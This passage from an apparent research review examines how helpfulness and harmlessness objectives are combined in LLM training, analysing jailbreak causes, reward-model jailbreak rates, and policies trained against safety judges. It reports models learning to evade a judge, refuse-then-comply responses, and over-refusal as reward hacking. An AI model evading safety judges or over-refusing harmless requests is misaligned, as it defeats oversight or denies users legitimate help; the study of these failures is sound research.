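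Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used other models to look for harm that Jev had missed. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's estimated probability of harm. Missed harm fell in all 11 of these runs, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. However, missed harm usually made up a larger share of the harm that remained (concentration).

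The result changed when they rounded Jev's probability to pass or fail. Escape then occurred in both Llama runs, where missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Yet the success rate of HarmBench's harmful requests fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have thought the training had worked. The rounded reward also gave the policy less to learn from, because every response received the same reward in 92% of groups of responses to harmful prompts.

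They also tried WildGuard, an open safety classifier, as the judge. Missed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, according to one of the two models used to check for it. Most of the responses behind this rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. The other model labelled very few of these responses unsafe and showed no increase.

Some of the apparent harm may not be real. Two people reviewed 200 responses from late in two Llama runs trained on Jev's probabilities. Of the responses that Jev had confidently passed but another model had flagged, only 13.3% received a final human label of "harmful", though the reviewers agreed with each other little better than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both stronger judges, caught only one of the ten confidently passed responses whose final label was harmful.

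In the same experiments, training affected needless refusals differently in the two models. Before training, Qwen refused 17.9% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. After the two main runs on Jev's probabilities, it refused 47.8% and 76.9%, while Llama's refusals fell in the corresponding runs. Adding a reward for helpfulness on ordinary prompts made Llama safer than the original model and slightly preferred to it overall, but Qwen remained less preferred than its original. The evidence therefore favours using graded judgements rather than pass-or-fail ones and having more than one model check for missed harm, though it comes from a few runs of each of two fairly small models.

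### Leaving the trade-off adjustable

A fixed priority also settles a disagreement in advance. Somebody has to choose the 14 categories of harm, the limit on average cost or the policy that defines a violation, and the trained model then applies that choice to everyone. An operator serving licensed firework technicians might reasonably want the detailed instructions, but can't easily get them if training has made the model almost unable to produce them.

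Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, makes the economic case for deciding later. The main model concerns yes-or-no predictions. Suppose a system estimates the probability $q$ that a request is malicious. If a needless refusal costs $c_{\text{FP}}$ and helping a malicious user costs $c_{\text{FN}}$, the best rule is to refuse when

$$q \ge \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}}$$

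An operator who thinks helping a malicious user is 9 times as bad as a needless refusal should refuse when the estimated probability that the user is malicious is at least 10%. For an operator who thinks it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Both can use the same estimates, and either can change the threshold without retraining.

The alternative is to build the costs into training by penalising one kind of mistake more heavily. If the model learned perfectly, this would lead to the same decisions, but Gans argues that in practice it can make the model learn less. Techniques that keep a model simple pull its estimates towards the middle, so requests with a 5% and a 15% chance of being malicious might end up with nearly the same score. No later threshold could then separate them. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, a model trained without built-in costs does at least as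 well for any costs applied later. Some common ways of weighting mistakes may not meet those conditions.

The result also holds only if the final decision-maker uses the estimates well. Gans finds that building preferences into the model can be better when people struggle to interpret probabilities or set thresholds. Similarly, in the analysis of RLHF, training on one fixed objective helps when that objective is stable and correct, but makes the model less adaptable when aims differ or change.

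Some methods already make the choice later. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the base model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost as the model generates a response. Operators could then set different balances for a medical service and a children's tutor without training two models.

Someone still has to set the threshold, and the user is sometimes the person the safety rule is meant to stop. Gans's argument for flexibility assumes that whoever chooses the threshold bears the consequences or at least cares about them, which a user seeking help with an attack does not. Flexibility therefore makes most sense where legitimate users or operators have different needs, and a fixed limit makes most sense where the harm would fall on other people. Developers can combine the two by fixing a limit for the most serious harms and leaving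 the balance adjustable within it, but they would still have to decide which harms need a fixed limit.

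## Whether merged objectives are what jailbreaks exploit

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that jailbreaks work both because safety training competes with the model's other training objectives and because it generalises to fewer kinds of prompt than the model's capabilities do.

The two causes need different fixes. If competition between helpfulness and harmlessness is the cause, a better way of combining them should make models harder to jailbreak. If safety training doesn't cover some prompts, developers need to extend it, and the combining rule matters less. Both causes can also apply to the same prompt.

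Some later work assumes the two causes are correct. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) sorts jailbreak tests by cause and scores models separately on each group. The scores show where a model is weak, but labelling a test with a cause doesn't prove that the cause is right.

### From the reward to the response

The penalised training objective connects the merged score to what the model does. Consider one prompt with two possible responses, a harmful answer $H$ and a refusal $R$. At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one response to the other must leave the objective unchanged, or a better policy would exist. Adding a little probability to a response $y$ changes the objective at the rate

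$$r(y) - \tau \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \tau$$

so this quantity has to be equal for $H$ and $R$. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(R)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(H)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(R)} + \frac{r(H)-r(R)}{\tau}$$

The left side is the log-odds that the trained policy gives the harmful answer rather than refusing. It equals the same log-odds under the reference policy, plus the difference in reward divided by the strength of the penalty.

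Suppose the merged score is helpfulness minus harm, a refusal always scores 1, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The numbers below are illustrative. The first column is a plain request, and each other column is a rewording that changes one thing.

| | Plain request | Helpfulness rises | Harm goes unnoticed | Reference policy shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the harmful answer | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Harm subtracted | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
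| Score of the harmful answer | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Difference from refusal, divided by $\tau$ | −4 | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| Log-odds under the reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Log-odds after training | −4 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Chance of the harmful answer | 1.8% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

In the second column, the harm score is the same as for the plain request, but the answer's helpfulness score has risen enough for it to win anyway. Merging makes this failure possible. In the third column, the helpfulness score is unchanged, but the reward model fails to recognise the harm, which is a failure of generalisation. Both failures produce the same behaviour, so a successful jailbreak alone isn't enough to tell which one caused it.

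The change in the last column comes from the model as it was before preference training, not from the reward. The new wording makes the harmful answer far more likely under that earlier model, and the reward is too weak to reverse this. Wei and colleagues define the first cause as competition between capability and safety objectives. That definition covers this case too, so evidence for competing objectives is not always evidence against merging preferences into one score.

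The formula describes the best policy only on prompts that training has covered thoroughly. A deployed model doesn't calculate a reward when a user types something new, so the policy's odds on a new prompt depend on how the network generalises from the prompts it trained on. For a jailbreak prompt, the formula gives the odds that the policy would have if developers trained it on that prompt.

Researchers often test the reward model alone because, when the penalty is weak, the outcome depends mainly on which response scores higher. With the penalty of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a lead of only 0.01 points would add 10 to the log-odds of the higher-scoring response, multiplying its odds by about 22,000, though real training stops well short of that.

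### What the reward models preferred

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2023, using their half-relabelled version of HH-RLHF. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-2-7B into three reward models, one on helpfulness labels, one on harmlessness labels and one on both. GPT-3.5 did the relabelling, and it agreed with the original human label 63% of the time when both used the same criterion.

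The test responses came from Wei and colleagues, who had given jailbreak prompts to ChatGPT and Claude. Siththaranjan and colleagues kept the prompts on which only one of the two models had stayed safe, which gave 187 pairs of responses. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the jailbroken response above the safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agrees with human choices on the ordinary helpfulness test set.

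| Labels used for training | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness model almost always preferred the safe response, but it was no better than chance at judging ordinary helpfulness. Adding the helpfulness labels restored most of that ability but raised the jailbreak rate nearly sevenfold. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that training one reward model on two competing objectives is one cause of jailbreaks. They connect this result to their theorem that rewards learned from pooled comparisons follow the Borda count.

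The rates correspond to 47 pairs in which the model trained on both kinds of label preferred the jailbroken response, and 7 in which the harmlessness model did. So there are at least 40 pairs that the harmlessness model ranked correctly and the merged model didn't. The second column of the illustrative table describes well what went wrong in the reward for those pairs.

The other 140 pairs, three-quarters of these successful jailbreaks, are less favourable to the theory. In these pairs, the merged reward model preferred the safe response, even though it pooled the two criteria under conditions designed to make them clash. ChatGPT or Claude had still given the harmful response. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI and Anthropic trained those products on their own rewards.

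The helpfulness result is also weaker than it looks. Siththaranjan and colleagues say the conflict arises because jailbroken responses are generally more helpful than refusals. If so, a reward model trained only on helpfulness should score the jailbroken response higher in a large majority of pairs, but it did so in only 98 of 187, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Perhaps many of the safe responses offered some other help, or the reward model was too crude to detect the difference.

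The relabelling limits how far the result applies to reward models trained on the original labels, because those models could recognise the type of prompt. A jailbreak that looked like an ordinary request for help could still fool such a model, but the error would be in classifying the prompt, which is closer to a failure of generalisation than to a conflict between objectives. The experiment shows that merging can cause this weakness, but not how much of it merging caused in reward models trained on the data as Anthropic released it.

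### Treating disagreement as a risk

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) as a remedy when nobody recorded which criterion a label followed. DPL trains a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. The range is meant to reflect disagreement between hidden contexts, so it doesn't shrink to a single score even with unlimited data.

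One version describes each response by a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and assumes a bell curve. The chance that $a$ beats $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a percentile. If $a$ leads by one point and both standard deviations are 0.5, $a$ should win 92% of the time. If $a$'s standard deviation is 3, the same lead predicts only 63%. A response that loses surprisingly often to much weaker rivals, but also beats much stronger ones, therefore ends up with a wide range. The other version is categorical. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten evenly spaced values and gives each response a probability for every value.

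These ranges yield a measure of how much hidden context affects a dataset:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(a)]}$$

The numerator of $r^2$ is the variation between responses in their average score. The denominator adds the average variation within a single response's range, so a low $r^2$ means that much of the variation comes from something missing from the reward model's input. In the bell-curve version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions $r^2$ was lowest on the combined labels, although neither was given information about the mixture. The scales differ, however, and a value of 0.53 came from combined labels in the bell-curve version but from harmlessness labels alone in the categorical one. A developer would therefore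 need a comparison dataset to know whether a given value is low.

Knowing that raters disagree doesn't by itself protect against jailbreaks. When Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the average of each range, DPL did worse than the ordinary merged reward model, with jailbreak rates of 30.5% for the bell-curve version and 32.1% for the categorical one. DPL helped when they instead scored each response by its 0.01-quantile, the value that its score has only a 1% chance of falling below.

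Suppose a jailbroken response's scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while the safe response's have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The jailbroken response ranks higher by mean. A more cautious rule ranks responses by their 0.01-quantile, which in a bell curve lies about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. That gives −1.5 for the jailbroken response and −0.2 for the safe one, so the safe response ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this reversal in a real pair of responses to a prompt about cutting down a stop sign.

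Cautious scoring cut the categorical version's jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. For a developer choosing a method, the more relevant comparison is with the ordinary merged model, which had a jailbreak rate of 25.1% and helpfulness accuracy of 68.2%. Measured against that model, the reduction in jailbreaks is 11.7 percentage points rather than 18.7. The bell-curve version's jailbreak rate fell to 20.3%, only nine pairs fewer than the ordinary model.

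Using a score near the bottom of the range is rather like taking the lower of two scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, so this result arguably supports treating safety as a limit. However, the method penalises any response on which raters disagree, even when the disagreement isn't about harm. This can include blunt medical advice or a fair answer to a political question, and the helpfulness test may not detect the problem.

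### Later tests on reward models

In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that one scoring function can't satisfy contradictory labels. Their method, POPL, keeps a set of scoring functions, in the hope that each group of raters will have at least one that reflects its preferences.

The procedure resembles selective breeding. It starts with many random candidates. The labelled comparisons are shuffled, and candidates that get the first one wrong are removed, then those that get the second wrong, and so on until one candidate is left or the comparisons run out. If all the remaining candidates get the same comparison wrong, they all stay. The survivor joins the next generation, and the comparisons are reshuffled to select another. Small random changes then produce new candidates, and the process repeats.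 Since each shuffle puts different comparisons first, the survivors should differ in which labels they satisfy.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the best policy for each group is Pareto optimal with respect to the pooled comparisons if the labels contain no noise. The labels here are clearly noisy, so the test on jailbreaks matters more than the proof. To produce a set of scoring functions, they varied only the last layer of a trained Llama-2-7B reward model, which took under an hour on one GPU. The usual score for a response is its average across the set. The cautious score is the 10th percentile, both for POPL and for Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, an older method that also produces many scoring functions but relies on the Bradley–Terry model.

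| Trained on both kinds of label | Jailbreak rate, usual score | Jailbreak rate, cautious score | Helpfulness accuracy, usual / cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | – | 68.2% / – |
| DPL, bell curve | 30.5% | 20.3% | 68.4% / 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | 32.1% | 13.4% | 66.2% / 66.2% |
| Bayesian Reward Extrapolation | 28.3% | 27.8% | 67.5% / 50.4% |
| POPL | 17.6% | 15.0% | 66.1% / 65.7% |

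POPL is the only method in the table that beats the ordinary reward model on its usual score. With cautious scoring, it comes close to categorical DPL. The figures for the ordinary model and DPL are identical to those from 2023, and every rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of the original 187 pairs. If Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues reused those pairs, POPL and categorical DPL differ by three pairs, far too few to tell which is better.

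The more direct test of the competition theory is to reduce the conflict in the data. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, tried this with comparisons from the existing UltraFeedback dataset. GPT-4 labelled 400 pairs of responses with the objectives they involved, then condensed those objectives into six that should conflict as little as possible. It then scored the responses on all six, and each pair was assigned to the objective on which its two responses differed most.

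To measure conflict, Jiang and colleagues first train a reward model on the whole dataset. They then train a copy further on one objective $i$ and see how much its accuracy on the others falls:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i}\big(\min\{\bar u_k-u_k,\,0\}\big)^2\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of objectives, and $u_k$ and $\bar u_k$ are the accuracies on objective $k$ before and after the further training. Gains count as zero and losses are squared, so a dataset with nine times the conflict has typical losses about three times as large.

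| | Objectives | Conflict $U$ | Jailbreak rate after initial training | Range after further training on one objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | 85.04 | 46.2% | 23.7% to 52.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 67.23 | 46.6% | 48.9% to 57.0% |
| Hummer | 6 | 8.99 | 46.4% | 28.8% to 49.6% |

Jiang and colleagues' initial results don't support their claim that Hummer reduces vulnerability to jailbreaks. Hummer has about a ninth of HH-RLHF's conflict but started with practically the same jailbreak rate. Its advantage appeared only when they trained the reward model further on individual objectives. No single objective raised Hummer's rate by more than 3.2 percentage points, while instruction-following raised UltraFeedback's by 10.4. This is useful to a developer who plans to adapt a reward model later, and it fits the idea that emphasising one aim can undo another.

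The equal starting rates alone do not refute the competition theory. The objectives that Jiang and colleagues discuss for Hummer include accuracy, depth, empathy, tone and specificity, none of which requires a refusal. A dataset can have little conflict because it contains few judgements about refusing, and training on it would do little to make a reward model score the safe response higher. However, HH-RLHF does contain such judgements, and its rate was just as high. That rate was also nearly twice the 25.1% that Siththaranjan and colleagues found with their relabelled version and the same size of model, so the absolute rates evidently depend a lot on the details of training and testing.

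All three studies tested how reward models rank existing responses, but none trained a policy on the new rewards and then attacked it. A policy trained on a cautious DPL score might learn to produce harmful responses to which the reward model wrongly assigns a narrow range of scores. The studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used Llama 2, so their percentages don't show how often current products fail.

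### The case for generalisation

The generalisation account is based on the difference in scale between pretraining and safety training. A model sees an enormous variety of text in pretraining and can follow instructions in most of the forms it has met, but safety training covers far fewer examples. *SG-Bench* (2024) notes that this training can't include every type of prompt that a model meets in use. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests in the forms its developers thought of may therefore answer the same request in another form, even though the new form doesn't strengthen any objective relative to the others.

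The generalisation account explains better than competition does why new jailbreaks keep appearing after developers block the old ones. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that new jailbreaks outpace model updates and that simply giving safety feedback more weight tends to produce models that refuse too much. If competition were the whole problem, a large enough safety weight should stop jailbreaks, though it would also cause needless refusals. Under the generalisation account, a model can refuse needlessly on familiar prompts and still be vulnerable on unfamiliar ones.

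The best recent evidence comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 base models with about a billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 collections of text. Two copies of each base model received the same safety training and then the same preference training, with only the order of the examples changed. They then gave all 150 models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, sampled 20 responses to each, and recorded how often each model failed to refuse.

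| What two models have in common | Correlation of failure rates, prompt by prompt | Best attack on one is also best on the other | A prompt that nearly always breaks one does so to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% | 75.0% |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 27% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | – | 58.7% |

The correlations in the table are corrected for sampling noise, and "nearly always" means at least nine times in ten. Two models built on the same pretraining run fail on almost the same prompts, but a second pretraining run on the same text, followed by the same safety training, produces a model with noticeably different weaknesses. Chang and colleagues also repeated one run twice from its original random seed, on different hardware and software. The original and its repeats had an average correlation of only 0.844, hardly more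 than runs with different seeds. Chance differences between runs therefore seem to affect a model's weaknesses, in addition to its developers' decisions.

These differences appeared in all 25 collections of text, in smaller models, and in 1,200 responses that two of the researchers labelled by hand. They also persisted when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with ones from other public datasets, including the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

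This is some evidence against the idea that merged preferences decide which jailbreaks work. All 150 models learned from the same preference comparisons, so any conflict in them was the same for every model, yet the pretraining run had a large effect on which prompts succeeded. The models also learned to refuse largely from demonstrations, before any preference training.

A correlation of 0.811 doesn't rule out competition between objectives. It means that separate runs share roughly two thirds of the prompt-to-prompt variation, which could be partly because they share a conflict between objectives and partly because some attacks are stronger than others. Competition could also be consistent with the differences between runs. Each pretraining run gives a different reference policy, so the same reward can produce different odds on the same prompt, as in the last column of the illustrative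 table. This explanation fits competition in Wei and colleagues' broad sense, but it doesn't support the narrower claim that merging is at fault, because the differences would come from the model before preference training.

The models' failure rates also varied for reasons other than the safety data. The choice of pretraining text accounted for about 49% of the variance between models, the run for 32% and the order of the later training examples for 19%, with wide margins of error. On average, the automatic judge counted 52.8% of responses to jailbreak prompts as failures to refuse, but it misses many refusals, and a manual audit lowered the estimate to 27.8%. Even the lower figure is high, though these are small research models and larger ones may behave differently.

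*MobileJailBench* (2026) tested 20 pairings of a model with a phone-operating agent and reports that refusals became rarer in 19 of them when the harm was implicit in the task. The average attack success rate stayed between 56% and 60%. We would expect this if models had learned to refuse requests that sound harmful but not to anticipate harmful consequences. A merged reward might contribute, but the result can be explained without one.

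The harmlessness-only reward model from 2023 is the best evidence on the other side. It ranked 180 of the 187 jailbreak pairs correctly, so its preference for safe responses carried over to jailbreak prompts. But a model that favours refusals everywhere would get the same result without recognising any harm, and the reward model's chance-level helpfulness accuracy is consistent with that. The reward model also has an easier task than the policy, because it scores a harmful answer that is already written, while the policy must start to refuse before any harmful text exists.

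### How to separate the two causes

Experiments with trained policies have so far changed too many things at once. Dai and colleagues added provocative prompts along with their limit on harm, and OpenAI changed its demonstrations along with its reward, so either a better combining rule or wider safety training could explain the improvements.

A cleaner experiment would vary the combining rule and the safety prompts separately. Researchers would train each base model in four ways, using every pairing of two combining rules and two prompt sets. One rule would fit a single reward model to pooled labels, and the other would keep harmlessness separate and use it as a limit. The narrow prompt set would contain only plain dangerous requests. The wide set would contain the same number of prompts but include several families of disguised requests. The researchers would keep at least one more family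 out of training, then attack every finished policy with every family.

If competition between merged objectives is the main cause, the limit should reduce successful attacks even in families that the wide set covers, where lack of coverage can't be the explanation. If poor generalisation is the main cause, then under either rule the wide set should help with the families it covers, and the family left out should remain dangerous. The two factors might also reinforce each other, because a limit on harm may be of little use until the safety prompts are varied enough for the harm model to detect the harm being limited.

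The researchers could learn more by examining each successful attack. They would take the harmful answer and a refusal to the same prompt, and score both with the pooled reward model and with one trained only on harmlessness:

- If the pooled model prefers the harmful answer and the harmlessness model prefers the refusal, the merged reward is at fault.
- If both prefer the harmful answer, the reward models have failed to recognise the harm.
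- If both prefer the refusal, the rewards ranked the responses correctly, and the fault lies in how the policy learned from them or in the reference policy it started from.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had the material for the first two checks, but their harmful answers came from other companies' models, so they couldn't do the third. A policy trained on the rewards being tested would make that check possible.

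Chang and colleagues' findings also affect how large such an experiment must be. They estimate that measuring a single model gives the typical failure rate for its pretraining data with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, and that using three base models reduces this to 1.99 points. A gap of three or four points between two training methods, each tried on one model, could easily be due to chance variation between runs. Using the same three or more base models for all four methods would remove much of that noise, because the methods could be compared within each base model.

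## Whether helpfulness and harmlessness must conflict

If merging helpfulness and harmlessness into one objective causes some jailbreaks, it matters whether the two must conflict. A conflict could come from the world, the training data, or how a model represents what it has learned, and each source would need a different remedy.

Helpfulness and harmlessness inherently conflict on a request if every response that fully helps the user also does harm. A request for bomb-making instructions is the obvious example, and a better dataset would not remove the conflict. Researchers can rule out such a conflict for a given request by finding one response that does well on both aims, but to prove one exists, they would have to show that even the best response anyone can write fails on one of them.

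Training data can create a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that isn't inherent in the two aims. In HH-RLHF's harmlessness comparisons, an evasive reply was often enough to win, so a reward model may learn to reward evasion everywhere. If the data cause the conflict, better labels should reduce it in the same model on the same requests.

A model could also learn from sensible data and still use the same internal parts for helpfulness and harmlessness in incompatible ways. Researchers can't establish this from correlations between scores; they have to change something inside the model and see what happens. If the model lacks the capacity for both aims, a larger model should show less conflict between them.

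### One reward model for both aims

Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF. They started with six language models that are small by current standards, the largest having 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both, using three random seeds for each choice of labels.

To see how much the mixed models kept of what the single-aim models had learned, they defined

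$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

Here $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ are the sets of test items that the helpfulness-only, harmlessness-only and mixed models judge correctly. Retention averaged 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. These figures are low, since a mixed model choosing at random would retain about half of the items with two candidate responses. Retention was higher for simple judgements, at 96% on one set of ordinary instruction-following comparisons and 87% on refusals of offensive requests. It was only 24% to 48% on four adversarial sets from a benchmark called LLMBar, which penalise answers that merely look helpful.

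Accuracy on individual tests helps explain the low adversarial figures. All four tests in this table use pairs, so random guessing would score 50%. XSTest contains both dangerous prompts and safe prompts that include alarming words.

| | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, easy) | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| Adversarial instructions (LLMBar, neighbour) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
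| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should respond | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers. But the same models chose the better of two ordinary answers only 17.8% of the time. A model that gives low scores to any answer that looks helpful would fail the ordinary test and pass the adversarial one, without judging answer quality in either. If this happened, the retention metric is counting the removal of a bias in the mixed models as a lost skill.

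Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons is a fairer measure of how much mixing the two aims hurts a model. In the SmolLM2 family, the smallest mixed model scored 64.4%, about 6 points below the average of the two single-aim models on their own parts of the data. The gap was 4 points for the middle size and 1 point for the largest. This trend is what we would expect if limited capacity caused the gap, and it suggests that the problem could be minor in a commercial model hundreds of times larger. The GPT-2 family shows no such trend, with gaps of roughly 5, 4 and 6 points from small to large. But GPT-2 large was barely better than GPT-2 small even when trained on one aim, so GPT-2 may be a poor test of the effect of size.

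### Refusing as a way to score well

The harmlessness-only models favor refusing safe requests, the opposite of a jailbroken model's failure to refuse harmful ones. On safe XSTest prompts, which might ask how to kill a frozen computer process, they preferred the refusal to the useful answer about 94% of the time. A policy trained on that reward could raise its score by refusing harmless requests.

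This over-refusal is reward hacking of the harmlessness objective, which is meant to prevent harm, because answering these prompts would cause none. A reward model that measured only harm would score the two responses about equally and pick the refusal about half the time. These models had instead learned to reward refusal itself, so a policy could score very well on harmlessness without getting any better at recognising danger. The early Anthropic policies that recommended therapy at any sign of displeasure were exploiting a similar flaw.

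Since the useful answers were safe, the problem here comes from the data rather than the aims. Adding helpfulness labels fixed much of it but lowered accuracy on dangerous prompts, by an amount that depended on model size. The smallest SmolLM2 model's accuracy rose from 8% to 66% on safe XSTest prompts but fell from 97% to 70% on dangerous ones. The largest model's accuracy rose from 4% to 68% on safe prompts and fell only from 99.8% to 98.1% on dangerous ones. On a separate set of dangerous requests, however, the largest model's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 69.0%.

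### Neurons that serve both aims

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause inside the models. For each aim, they measured how strongly every neuron responded to the relevant part of HH-RLHF and selected the 10% that responded most strongly. They then ablated those neurons (set their outputs to zero). Ablating the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 12 points and slightly improved results on helpfulness tests. Ablating the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness-only models lowered results on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised them on harmlessness tests by about 5.

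Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each group of neurons promotes its own objective and often suppresses the other. The results may instead show that ablation removed information from the reward models, making their judgements more random. After ablation, the harmlessness-only models' accuracy rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on safe XSTest prompts and fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on dangerous ones. Both figures moved towards 50%, the accuracy expected from random judgements. The finding that ablation squeezes the scores together near zero also fits this explanation.

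The results on shared neurons are more informative. About half of the neurons on at least one aim's list were on both, compared with 30% for lists drawn at random from the same layers. Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Ablating the neurons found on only one list lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is about twice as large as either single-list group, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a big difference.

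Ablation shows that the shared neurons matter but not what they do, so Tanwar and Atanasova used patching to find out. They copied the neurons' activity into the mixed model, once from the helpfulness-only model and once from the harmlessness-only model, and noted whether accuracy on each test rose or fell. They scored the result +1 if both changes went in the same direction and −1 if they went in opposite directions. The shared neurons averaged −0.50 on harmlessness tests, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, which is hardly a difference.

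So the two kinds of training leave conflicting information in some of the same neurons, at least for judgements about safety. This doesn't show that sharing neurons causes the mixed models' errors. The single-aim models learned opposite preferences about refusals from their labels, so activity copied from the two models should push a third model in opposite directions wherever those preferences are stored. Patching shows where the disagreement is, but the labels may have caused it. Stronger evidence would be a mixed model that does better on the same labels when the two aims are forced to use separate neurons.

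### An agent that could have satisfied both aims

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies language models that act through tools instead of only talking. It uses ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to carry out badly. In one task, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and changed the record.

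A judge model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and again for helpfulness. Typical scores are:

| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Notices what is missing and offers clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

The last row shows that helpfulness and harmlessness needn't conflict on tasks of this kind. In Plaut's training data of 3,888 attempts by 27 models, the helpfulness and safety scores were practically unrelated ($R^2 = 0.01$). One judge gave GPT-5.1, one of those models, an average of 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety.

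Plaut then trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the score of a response with $\tau \ln\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, so training directly raises the probability of winning responses relative to losing ones. Some runs chose the winning attempt by safety score, some by helpfulness score, some by one and then the other, and some by the average of the two.

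Runs that made a model safer also tended to make it less helpful. A straight line explained 77% of the variation between runs, and joint training on the average score gave a result on the same line. No run clearly improved on this trade-off, although the training data contained many attempts that were both safe and helpful.

Most of these runs pursued one aim at a time, so a trade-off among them isn't surprising. Joint training is the better test of whether the aims must conflict, but a rule for building its dataset made that test hard to pass. Plaut kept a pair of attempts only if their average scores differed by at least 2 points. The highest possible average is 3, so the losing attempt could average no more than 1. A refusal that scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness averages 1.5, as does a reckless success with the reverse scores, so neither could be the losing attempt. The joint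 dataset therefore had no pair in which a careful success beat either one. A model trained on it could learn to avoid failing at both aims, but it got no direct training to prefer doing well at both over doing well at one.

Plaut also points out that the joint datasets were small, with 2,093 or 3,580 pairs depending on the judge, compared with more than 10,000 for each aim alone. Training on them three times instead of once only partly made up for this. Plaut leaves the cause of the result open. Given these two problems, the result is weak evidence that safety and helpfulness are incompatible.

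The order of training also mattered. Models trained on safety and then on helpfulness averaged 84% on a scale where 0% is the safety of a model trained only on helpfulness and 100% is the safety of one trained only on safety. In the reverse order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived, depending on the strength of the penalty. Plaut guesses that safe behaviour in these tasks is already close to a local optimum for helpfulness, so training on helpfulness afterwards did little to undo it. If so, the aims overlap more than the straight line suggests. But Plaut hasn't ruled out the simpler possibility that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

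### Methods that report gains on both

Two methods keep helpfulness and harmlessness separate until each update. They compute a gradient for each aim, meaning the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves that aim fastest. If the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, a small step along either one worsens performance on the other aim.

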